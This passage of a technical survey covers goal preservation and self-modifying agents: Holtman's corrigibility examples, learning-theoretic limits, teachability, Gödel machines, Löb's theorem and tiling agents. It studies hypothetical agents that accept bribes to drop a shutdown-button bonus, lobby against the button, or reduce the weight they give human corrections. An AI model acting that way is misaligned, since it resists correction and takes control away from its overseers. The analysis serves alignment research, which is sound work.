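
The bonus is part of the reward function, so the agent now has to preserve it too. Holtman models the agent on the realistic agents above and gives it chances to alter its reward function. One option changes the reward for electric cars before the button press. The agent is indifferent to a new reward of 0.5 or 1.5, because it would still build petrol cars at 2 each. It refuses a new reward of 2 or more, because its successor might then build electric cars. So it protects its behaviour rather than the exact reward values, as the theorem allows.

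Then a creature that Holtman calls the Bribal Cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the bonus. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. Its successor immediately spends five steps lobbying against the button. Under the original function, each of those steps wastes one car, so the six free cars outweigh the five lost.

The agent has made no error. Omohundro's last premise is false in this world, because another consequence of the change makes up for the harm it does. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues excludes such cases by assumption. In their model, the agent's observations may depend on its actions in the world but never on its self-modifications, so nobody can reward it for making one. Hibbard likewise assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, which rules out bribes because a briber has to be able to check that the agent made the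 change.

The same can happen with the button. Suppose a sponsor does work worth 0.6 per step, by the agent's original function, for as long as the agent has the constant function installed. Pressing is then worth $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$ to a realistic agent, compared with 5 for working, so it presses the button. The work gets done, but the agent is now indifferent to whether it continues.

A penalty for changing the function raises the bribe needed to make the agent accept the change. With a penalty of 10,000, Holtman's agent refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. The threshold rises by 5,000 cars because each petrol car is worth 2. But with a very high penalty, the agent might put much of its capacity into protecting its reward function from giant meteorites. An extortionist could also demand two cars by threatening to alter the function, and the agent would hand them over even if the threat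 were barely credible. No penalty helps if the agent can't prevent the change, as when an unstoppable weasel chews through its wiring. Holtman concludes that nobody can prove an agent corrigible without some assumptions about what the universe contains.

### Which learning algorithms break the argument

Many agents learn by methods that do not meet the premises. A *model-free* agent learns how much reward its actions bring without predicting their consequences, so it cannot judge an imagined future by its present utility function. If it can alter its reward function and once presses the button by accident, it receives rewards of 1 from then on, learns that pressing brings high reward, and behaves like the hedonistic agent even though nobody intended it to.

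*Off-policy* methods such as Q-learning estimate the value of one policy while the agent follows another, which conflicts with the premise about predicting later behaviour. Suppose that the button makes the agent idle until the end of the trial but changes neither the rewards nor how the world looks. Q-learning values each situation by the best action available, even if the agent won't take it, so it learns that pressing is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, as the ignorant agent believes. SARSA, a similar but *on-policy* method, uses the action that the agent actually takes next. That action is to idle, so SARSA learns the realistic value, 0.

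A learned reward function can also assign value to its own replacement. If people consistently praise a system for accepting updates, it may learn to value accepting them for its own sake. The system might then best serve its present goal by adopting a different one. This could help designers correct the system, but the function might also favour changes they would reject.

### Keeping the goal and losing the ability to learn

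An agent can keep its utility function unchanged and still damage its ability to learn how to achieve its goal. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call this the *utility-learning tension*. A change the agent makes to itself may raise its utility on the evidence it has while weakening the conditions for learning from new evidence.

The result uses a measure from statistical learning theory. A learner picks a prediction rule from a class of rules, and the *VC dimension* of the class is the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. If the learner sorts numbers into two groups by the sign of a polynomial of degree $d$, the VC dimension is $d+1$. With $d = 9$, any labeling of ten different numbers has a polynomial that fits it, even if the labels come from coin tosses, so a perfect score on ten examples is no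 evidence that the rule will work on an eleventh. Raising the degree never worsens the best fit to existing examples and often improves it.

If the VC dimension is finite, some fixed number of examples is enough to find nearly the best rule in the class with high probability, wherever the data come from. If it is infinite, no number is enough for every source of data. Wang and colleagues apply this classical theorem to agents that can change their own class of rules. Let $\mathcal{G}$ contain every rule in every class that the agent's way of modifying itself could lead to. Then

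$$\text{learning has such a guarantee} \iff \mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}) \text{ is finite.}$$

Limiting the VC dimension of each class separately is not enough. A class with a single rule has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that can move among all such classes can reach every possible rule.

This does not conflict with the theorem about realistic agents. The agent that Wang and colleagues describe accepts any change that it can prove will immediately increase utility, so it ignores later consequences that a realistic agent would count. Their proof that an agent will keep expanding without limit also assumes that its utility function includes a bonus for capacity itself. Without the bonus, such expansion is still possible unless something stops it, but the proof does not show that it must happen.

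They propose a *Two-Gate* rule. An agent may adopt a new version only if the version stays within a class of limited VC dimension, fixed in advance, and clearly does better on separate validation data:

$$\text{new measured error} \le \text{old measured error} - (2\varepsilon + \tau).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest likely error in each of the two measurements, and $\tau$ is the improvement required. If $\varepsilon$ is 3 percentage points and $\tau$ is 2, the new version's measured error must be at least 8 points lower. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least 2 points. An agent that starts at 30% error, when the best possible is 10%, can make at most ten changes. The rule also rejects real improvements too small to meet the threshold.

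The agent might gain utility in the short run by weakening the rule, so the rule itself needs protection, and so does whatever protects it. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or allowing only changes to it that provably keep the capacity limit. They do not claim to have solved this regress.

The guarantees also assume that all examples come independently from one unchanging source. An agent whose actions affect what it sees next violates this assumption, as the mouse does when it chooses which maze to explore. An agent can lose a guarantee that covers every possible source of data and still learn from the data it actually gets. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn far better than such worst-case bounds predict.

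### Becoming harder to teach

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, extend the idea to human correction. They call an agent *teachable* if it can still absorb corrections, new constraints and new goals after any modification its overseers permit. They suggest that agents may face instrumental pressure to become less teachable, because corrections can reduce an agent's expected utility.

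Their simplest example is a learner with one channel for task rewards and another for human corrections. It gradually edits its update rule to give corrections less weight. It keeps improving at its task and may pass every test of its present behaviour, but the same amount of correction now changes it very little. An agent might also become hard to correct by discarding concepts such as consent or deception, so that corrections that depend on them no longer generalise, or by rejecting any modification that would make it easier to correct.

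Wang and colleagues offer this pressure as a hypothesis. It follows naturally from the case of the realistic agent that stops its own value learning, but only if the agent expects corrections to lower its utility. Corrections that help it do its task better would give it a reason to stay teachable. An agent can also become less teachable without choosing to, since deep neural networks that train for a long time on changing data can lose some of their ability to learn. A test for teachability therefore has to measure how much a correction changes later behaviour, and a loss of teachability would not by itself show that the agent was protecting its goal.

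### Agents without an explicit utility function

The theorems about goal preservation assume that the agent maximises a utility function and has an action that can replace that function. A language-model agent usually has neither. Its goal is a piece of text in its prompt, and its behaviour depends on that text, on its training and on everything else it has read during the task. Over a long task it may gradually stop pursuing the goal it was given, which researchers call *goal drift*. This can happen without the agent ever deciding to change its goal. If the network's weights stay fixed, the agent follows a single policy throughout, so in the formal sense it does not modify itself, but the policy serves the stated goal less well after long histories than after short ones. The theorems do not rule this out, because they assume that the first policy is already optimal after every history. To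 detect drift, an observer has to compare the goal that best explains the agent's early actions with the one that best explains its later actions, which requires a method of goal attribution.

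## Whether an agent can prove that a successor will keep its goal

The realistic agent keeps its goal because it is assumed to know exactly what every modification would do. An agent without that knowledge has to reason about what its successor will do and decide when to rely on its conclusions. Under the strictest standard, the agent makes a change only after proving that the change serves its present goal.

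### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the best-known design of this kind. The machine's program has two parts. One acts on the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, the possible environments and the utility function. Utility is typically the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life, minus a penalty for computation.

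The search looks for a new program together with a proof of a *target theorem*, which compares two options at a particular time:

$$u(\text{switch to the new program}) > u(\text{keep running the present one}).$$

If the machine finds such a proof in time, it switches. The new program may rewrite almost everything, including the proof searcher and the utility function, but the machine evaluates the switch with its present utility function. For example, pressing a lever repeatedly might bring the most reward, while the initial program starts with a long set-up phase that brings none. A short proof can then show that it is better to stop the set-up and start pressing.

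Schmidhuber proves that every such switch is globally optimal, meaning that it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another program later. This holds because the utility of continuing to run the present program already includes everything that program might find later. Suppose a new program would raise future reward from 100 to 110, but the search would soon find one worth 150. The target theorem is then false, because switching yields 110 and continuing to search yields nearly 150, so the machine should keep searching.

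This does not make the machine the best possible program, or guarantee that it ever improves. The theorem is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial proof searcher. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove useful, and that in some environments it can never prove a target theorem. His proof assumes only that the axioms are consistent. That seems too weak, because a consistent system can still prove false statements, and the argument requires axioms whose consequences are true.

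The initial search divides its time among programs that write proofs. In phase $i$, a program with prior probability $P$ runs for $2^iP$ steps. Suppose a 20-bit program has probability $2^{-20}$ and needs 1,000 steps to write a proof. It first gets enough time in phase 30, and by the end of that phase the machine has run for up to about two billion steps. The standard measure of efficiency excludes this factor of two million because it is constant, but the machine's utility depends on it, so the machine may have good reason to replace its own searcher.

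It is harder than it looks to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worthwhile, although Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy. A faster searcher finds later rewrites sooner, which is an advantage only if those rewrites are improvements. They are improvements if everything provable from the machine's axioms is true, but the machine cannot prove this about its own axioms.

### Löb's theorem

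Let $S$ be a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can list. Write $S \vdash \varphi$ for "$S$ proves $\varphi$", and $\Box\varphi$ for the same claim as a statement inside $S$. People who rely on $S$ believe that $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ for every $\varphi$: if $S$ proves something, it is true. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that $S$ itself can prove this only for statements that it can already prove:

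$$\text{if } S \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } S \vdash \varphi.$$

If $\varphi$ is the statement $0=1$, then $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ means that $S$ is consistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists the four things that the proof needs. The first is a self-referential sentence $\psi$, equivalent to "if $S$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". The others are rules about proofs:

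- *Distribution*: if $S$ proves an implication and its premise, it proves the conclusion.
- *Positive introspection*: if $S$ proves something, it proves that it does, so $\Box\psi \to \Box\Box\psi$.
- *Necessitation*: from any theorem $\psi$ of $S$, one may infer the theorem $\Box\psi$.

The proof then takes ten lines:

| Line | $S$ proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ | assumption |
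| 2 | $\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \to \varphi)$ | choice of $\psi$ |
| 3 | $\Box\psi \to \Box(\Box\psi \to \varphi)$ | line 2, necessitation and distribution |
| 4 | $\Box\psi \to (\Box\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi)$ | line 3 and distribution |
| 5 | $\Box\psi \to \Box\Box\psi$ | positive introspection |
| 6 | $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$ | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | $\Box\psi \to \varphi$ | lines 6 and 1 |
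| 8 | $\psi$ | lines 7 and 2 |
| 9 | $\Box\psi$ | line 8 and necessitation |
| 10 | $\varphi$ | lines 7 and 9 |

Löb's theorem can be useful to agents. Suppose that two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof in $S$ that the other will. Let $\varphi$ be the statement that both cooperate. If $S$ proves $\varphi$, each program finds its proof, so both cooperate. This argument can be carried out in $S$, so $S$ proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$. By Löb's theorem, $S$ then proves $\varphi$, so both programs find their proofs and cooperate.

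### The Löbian obstacle

The same theorem is a problem for an agent that builds successors. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models self-modification with *tiling agents*, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. The pattern should repeat from one generation to the next, like tiles across a floor.

Suppose a robot guards a store of cheese, and its goal $G$ is that the cheese stays safe. It takes an action only if $S$ proves that the action leads to $G$. It would like to build a successor with the same rule and the same system. For any action $c$ that the successor might take, the robot can try to reason as follows:

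1. If the successor does $c$, then $S$ proves $c \to G$.
2. If $S$ proves $c \to G$, then $c \to G$ is true.
3. So if the successor does $c$, the cheese stays safe.

The robot can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 2 has the form $\Box(c\to G)\to(c\to G)$, and by Löb's theorem $S$ proves it only if $S$ proves $c\to G$. If $S$ proved line 2 for every action, it would also prove that every action, including "burn the cheese", leads to $G$. The rule would then permit any action, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*.

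The robot could avoid line 2 by proving separately that each thing the successor will do is safe. But it would then have to do the successor's thinking in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) attribute the *Vingean principle* to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Under this principle, a theorem about trust in successors must allow for a first agent that can't predict what its successor will do. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein list Vingean reflection as one of four problems in designing highly reliable agents, along with world-models, decision theory and uncertainty about logical facts.

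An agent that accepts only successors it can prove are good will miss some good ones, because no method recognises every improvement. The ones it misses for this reason could all be contrived. But because of Löb's theorem, it also rejects the most natural candidate, a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

### Successors with weaker systems

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let $S_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each $S_{n+1}$ add to $S_n$ the axioms that whatever $S_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $S_5$ can prove line 2 for a successor that uses $S_4$, and that successor can approve one that uses $S_3$. An agent that uses $S_0$ can't approve a successor in this way, so if an agent starts with $S_{1000}$ and replaces itself every day, the replacements end after 1000 days.

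Starting with a stronger system allows a longer chain of successors, but the chain still ends. Logicians can extend the hierarchy beyond all the finite levels, to a system $S_\omega$ that can prove the soundness of every $S_n$. But a robot with $S_\omega$ still has to give its successor some particular lower system, perhaps $S_{1000000}$, which has only finitely many levels below it. Chains that start at still higher levels also end, because every descending sequence of levels is finite. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor, which is odd for an agent that modifies itself to become more capable.

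### Two constructions without a countdown

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also present two constructions that avoid this loss of strength. The first uses an endless chain of systems $T_0, T_1, T_2, \ldots$, each of which can prove the next one sound. Such a chain is inconsistent if the systems assert this without any condition, so each has an escape clause:

$$T_n = \text{arithmetic} + \big(\psi(n) \to \text{whatever } T_{n+1} \text{ proves is true}\big).$$

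Here $\psi(n)$ is the statement that no number up to $n$ encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZFC is consistent, $T_n$ can prove $\psi(n)$ by a finite calculation, so the clause never takes effect.

The clause still makes the chain consistent. If ZFC had a contradiction, the chain would stop at the number that encodes it, leaving an ordinary finite hierarchy. ZFC can therefore prove "if ZFC is inconsistent, $T_0$ is consistent". If $T_0$ had a contradiction, ZFC could verify the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent.

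The drawback is that every system in the chain proves that ZFC is inconsistent, and hence that the chain ends somewhere, which is almost certainly false. This does no harm for safety conditions in a world that a computer could simulate. If a system proved "the cheese is never stolen" and the cheese were stolen, a finite record would show the theft. The system could prove the theft from that record, contradicting itself, so a consistent system never proves a false claim of this kind.

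Goals of the form "sooner or later" are less secure. Suppose each mouse in a series can fetch the cheese today or leave it to the next mouse, which uses the next system in the chain. Mouse 0 knows that mouse 1 will do only what $T_1$ proves will get the cheese fetched. Since $T_0$ treats the theorems of $T_1$ as true, mouse 0 can prove that leaving the cheese to mouse 1 will work. If every later mouse reasons the same way, no mouse ever fetches the cheese. Yudkowsky calls this the *procrastination paradox*.

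The second construction, *parametric polymorphism*, uses the same system in every generation. In a simple version, the system has a symbol $\kappa$ for an unspecified whole number and the following axiom for every statement $\varphi$:

$$\text{if } \kappa > 0 \text{ and the system proves } \varphi(\kappa), \text{ then } \varphi(\kappa-1).$$

The robot acts only if it proves that the cheese will be safe now and for $\kappa$ further steps. Suppose it builds a successor with the same rule, which takes over at the next step. The successor will act only if it proves that the cheese will be safe at that step and for $\kappa$ more. Given that the successor has such a proof, the axiom lets the robot conclude that the cheese will be safe at that step and for $\kappa-1$ more. The robot checks the present step directly, which completes the proof its own rule requires, so it approves the successor.

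All theorems of this system are true for every value of $\kappa$. When $\kappa=0$ the axiom is vacuous, when $\kappa=1$ it implies only that the theorems are true for $\kappa=0$, and so on. We can therefore see from outside the system that the cheese will be safe forever.

The robot can't reach that conclusion by this argument, because the argument proves safety for $\kappa$ steps but not for every number of steps. The robot also relies on its successor's proofs a little less than on its own, although both use the same system. If the successor proves a plain fact, such as "the trap is empty", the robot can conclude only that if $\kappa>0$, the trap is empty.

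Researchers later looked for environments in which such agents function. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) explains that certain proof-based agents can tile whenever they can prove some basic properties of their environment, and shows that causal graphs with a specific structure meet this condition.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, broadens the problem. He imagines a machine that may act once it has verified a statement $A$, and describes four situations in which it seems to know that $A$ is true but can't act:

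- An assistant that uses the same system has proved $A$. The machine still has to retrieve the proof and check every line.
- The machine has a short proof that a proof of $A$ exists, but the proof of $A$ itself is too long to write out.
- The machine needs "$A(n)$ for every $n$". It has proved that each case is provable, but it can't prove the general statement.
- The machine has proved "$A$, or $A$ is provable", without knowing which.

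Programming the machine to act on $\Box A$ as well as on $A$ resolves the first two situations but not the others. Weaver instead adds a predicate, here written $\triangle A$, for "$A$ is assertible", meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for $A$. His *capture* axiom allows inferring $\triangle A$ from $A$. He leaves out the *release* principle, $\triangle A \to A$, because it would imply that every justification is sound, including those that use the principle itself.

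The resulting system can prove that everything it proves is assertible, $\Box A \to \triangle A$. This resolves all four situations:

| What the machine has proved | Next step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $\Box A$ | $\Box A \to \triangle A$ | $\triangle A$ |
| $\Box A(n)$ for every $n$ | $\triangle A(n)$ for every $n$ | $\triangle(A(n)$ for every $n)$ |
| $A$ or $\Box A$ | each half implies $\triangle A$ | $\triangle A$ |

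The first row covers both the assistant and the long proof. The designers then let the machine act on $\triangle A$. Weaver proves that this is safe by showing that, if the original arithmetic axioms are true and $A$ is a false statement of arithmetic, the system never proves $A$, $\triangle A$, $\triangle\triangle A$ or $A$ with any larger number of triangles in front.

The system avoids contradiction partly by giving up, for statements about assertibility, the ordinary law that every statement is either true or false. For example, it proves that the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" is false, but it can't prove that the sentence is not assertible. Adding either the missing law or the release principle would cause trouble here.

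The robot can therefore prove "if the successor does $c$, it is assertible that the cheese stays safe", but it can't prove that the cheese *will* stay safe. The designers take that last step for it when they let it act on assertibility, relying on a theorem they proved from outside the system.

Each generation also adds another $\triangle$. If the rule accepts at most five $\triangle$s, each successor has to accept one fewer than its predecessor, and the countdown returns. A rule with no maximum avoids the countdown, but the robot may not know how many $\triangle$s its successor's proof will have, and it isn't obvious that the robot can use Weaver's axioms to get from "some number of $\triangle$s" to a particular number.

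### Trust in degrees of belief

An agent might instead rely on probabilities. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Self-reference still causes difficulties. Let $D$ be the sentence "my probability for $D$ is less than one half". An agent that knew its own probabilities exactly could not assign $D$ any value. If it assigned 0.4, it would be certain that $D$ was true and should assign 1, and if it assigned 0.6, it would be certain that $D$ was false and should assign 0.

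Christiano and co-authors proved in 2013, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, that almost exact self-knowledge is possible. There is a coherent assignment of probabilities $P$ such that, for every sentence $\varphi$ and all rational numbers $a<b$,

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P\big(a < P(\varphi) < b\big) = 1.$$

The $P$ inside the brackets is the agent's own symbol for its probabilities. The agent can know each probability to a million decimal places, but not exactly. It gives $D$ a probability of exactly one half, but remains unsure whether the probability it gives $D$ is a tiny amount lower than one half.

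This result shows that such an assignment exists, but no program can compute it. An agent can also know its beliefs without trusting them. If it learned for certain that its probability for $D$ was at least one half, for example, it would have to conclude that $D$ was false.

Garrabrant and co-authors described a computable reasoner, the *logical inductor*, in *Logical Induction* (2016). It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as it computes more. Its defining property is that no efficient strategy for betting against its probabilities can win without limit while risking only a limited amount. Their *self-trust theorem* compares the inductor's beliefs on day $n$ with those on a later day $f(n)$:

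$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot w\big] \;\gtrsim\; p\cdot\mathbb{E}_n[w].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 otherwise. The weight $w$ is 0 if the later probability of $\varphi_n$ is at most $p$, is 1 if that probability exceeds $p$ by at least a small margin, and rises smoothly in between. The symbol $\gtrsim$ means that any shortfall of the left side below the right shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

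Suppose $\varphi_n$ is "this program keeps its goal intact for a million steps" and $p=0.9$. If today's expected weight is 0.5, today's expected product should be at least about $0.9\times0.5=0.45$. The inductor therefore defers to the conclusions it expects to reach later, without needing the reasoning behind them. The smooth weight matters because a sharp threshold fails on sentences such as $D$.

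The theorem holds only in the limit and gives no guarantee for any particular day. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The theorem also covers only the inductor's own later beliefs about mathematics, so it doesn't establish that a successor will have the same goal or act well on its beliefs.

### Logics of belief without the obstacle

Löb's theorem applies to belief as well as to proof if the agent's beliefs satisfy the same four conditions. Ahrenbach shows that this undermines S5, the usual logic of knowledge, and the weaker S4. In both logics, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows this principle. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows every statement, including false ones.

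KD45, the usual logic of belief, has no such principle, but its agents never believe a contradiction. The implication "if the agent believes a contradiction, then the contradiction is true" therefore has a false premise, which makes it true. The agent believes this implication, so by Löb's theorem it believes the contradiction.

Ahrenbach proposes two *Löb-safe* logics, called Reasonable and Supported, which drop positive introspection, the axiom that an agent who knows or believes something also knows or believes that it does. He keeps self-referential sentences because people can reason about them, and he is not prepared to give up the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. He also keeps distribution and necessitation, which belong to every normal modal logic. A logic of knowledge must also drop negative introspection, the axiom that an agent who does not know something knows that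 it does not, because together with the truth of knowledge it implies positive introspection.

Dropping positive introspection can remove the contradiction for belief, but not for knowledge. Richard Montague showed in 1963 that, even without positive introspection, necessitation conflicts with the principle that whatever is known is true. The conflict arises over the sentence "I do not know this sentence". If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know it. This argument proves the sentence, so by necessitation the agent knows it. A consistent logic of knowledge has to weaken one of these two principles or restrict which sentences it covers.

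Agents that rely on formal proofs can't take this route, because they can't give up positive introspection. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, so any system with enough arithmetic can prove that it has proved a statement whenever it has done so.

### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues extend the idea of tiling to agents that do not use proofs. In their definition, a set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them, and one agent *trusts* another if the first would not prefer to modify the second. The definition also covers people deciding whether to trust an AI system, and AI systems that should let people make their own decisions.

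Their theorems concern *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay has an expected gain of $0.5\times100-0.5\times10=45$ dollars. An ordinary agent refuses once it sees heads, so before the toss it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that pays. A UDT agent has no such reason, because it would already pay.

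In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the environment is *fair*, meaning that utility depends only on how the agent behaves and not on how it came to behave that way. They prove that the agent then never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. For every such policy, another policy produces the same behaviour without self-modification and has the same expected utility. They consider this result unsatisfying, because the agent settles everything in advance with one calculation and no agent has to trust another.

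In UDT 1.0, the agent chooses each action separately, so it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or green button twice. At the second press it doesn't remember the first, though it always knows whether it is making the first or second choice. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability 0.8, green has an expected value of $2 and red $4, so it presses red. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself to choose both buttons together.

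A first theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes that these problems do not arise, and Demski and colleagues concede that the result depends too heavily on this assumption. In a better theorem, the agent knows the rule by which it will make its later choices, but not the choices themselves, as the Vingean principle requires. Each self-modification may fix only one other choice and can't force further modifications. Given fairness and some assumptions about coordination, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

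The proof relies on the strong assumption that the agent expects its later choice to be as valuable as if it already knew which choice was best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof also requires the agent to have probabilities about its own probabilities, which raises the difficulties that Christiano and co-authors studied.

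The theorems rule out only a strict preference for self-modification, so an agent may still modify itself when it rates modifying and not modifying equally. The fairness condition also excludes rewards for the modification itself, such as the free cars that Holtman's agent accepted in exchange for deleting part of its reward function.

Demski and colleagues present their results as mathematical sketches and hope to extend them to agents with limited computing power, starting from logical induction. UDT judges actions by the agent's initial beliefs, which are nearly arbitrary in a logical inductor. UDT also needs probabilities for everything the agent might come to believe, but a sentence listing all the agent's current probabilities is longer than any sentence to which the agent has assigned a probability so far. Demski and colleagues conjecture that extra conditions on the agent's beliefs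 about very long sentences would help.

### Do agents that never prove anything face the obstacle?

The usual argument for taking the Löbian obstacle seriously is that it affects any agent that must trust its own reasoning. This answers an objection someone might raise, that logicians created the problem by giving their agents an unreasonable rule, since people and most of the systems they build change their habits and plans without formal proofs.

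Taken literally, this reply is too strong, because logical inductors trust their future beliefs in the limit, and the UDT agents have no motive to change themselves under the stated assumptions. A weaker version is still correct. If an agent's only reason to trust its successor is that they reason alike, an error in that reasoning can affect both the successor and the agent's judgement of it.

Moser and colleagues show a related difficulty for any automatic gate that approves or rejects changes, whether it uses proofs, tests or a learned model. They build a candidate program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it. A gate that never approves a bad change must therefore reject this candidate, which makes the candidate a good one. Someone who trusts the gate can work out that the candidate is good, but the gate can't approve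 it on that basis. The case is contrived, and a successor that wasn't built to contradict the gate's verdict need not cause the same problem.

How much confidence an agent needs in each successor depends on how often it modifies itself. To have a 99% chance of keeping its goal through 10,000 modifications, it can accept a risk of only about one in a million each time, if the risks are independent. Establishing this by testing, with 95% confidence, takes about three million trials without a failure. A proof can give more confidence if the agent's model of the world is accurate, though an agent that modifies itself only twice has much less need for one.

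Even an agent that demands proof can sometimes avoid the obstacle by not relying on its successor's reasoning. If a fixed filter limits the successor to a list of actions already proven safe, the cheese-guarding robot has to prove things only about the filter and the list. But if the successor may add any action it proves safe, the robot again has to trust its successor's proofs.
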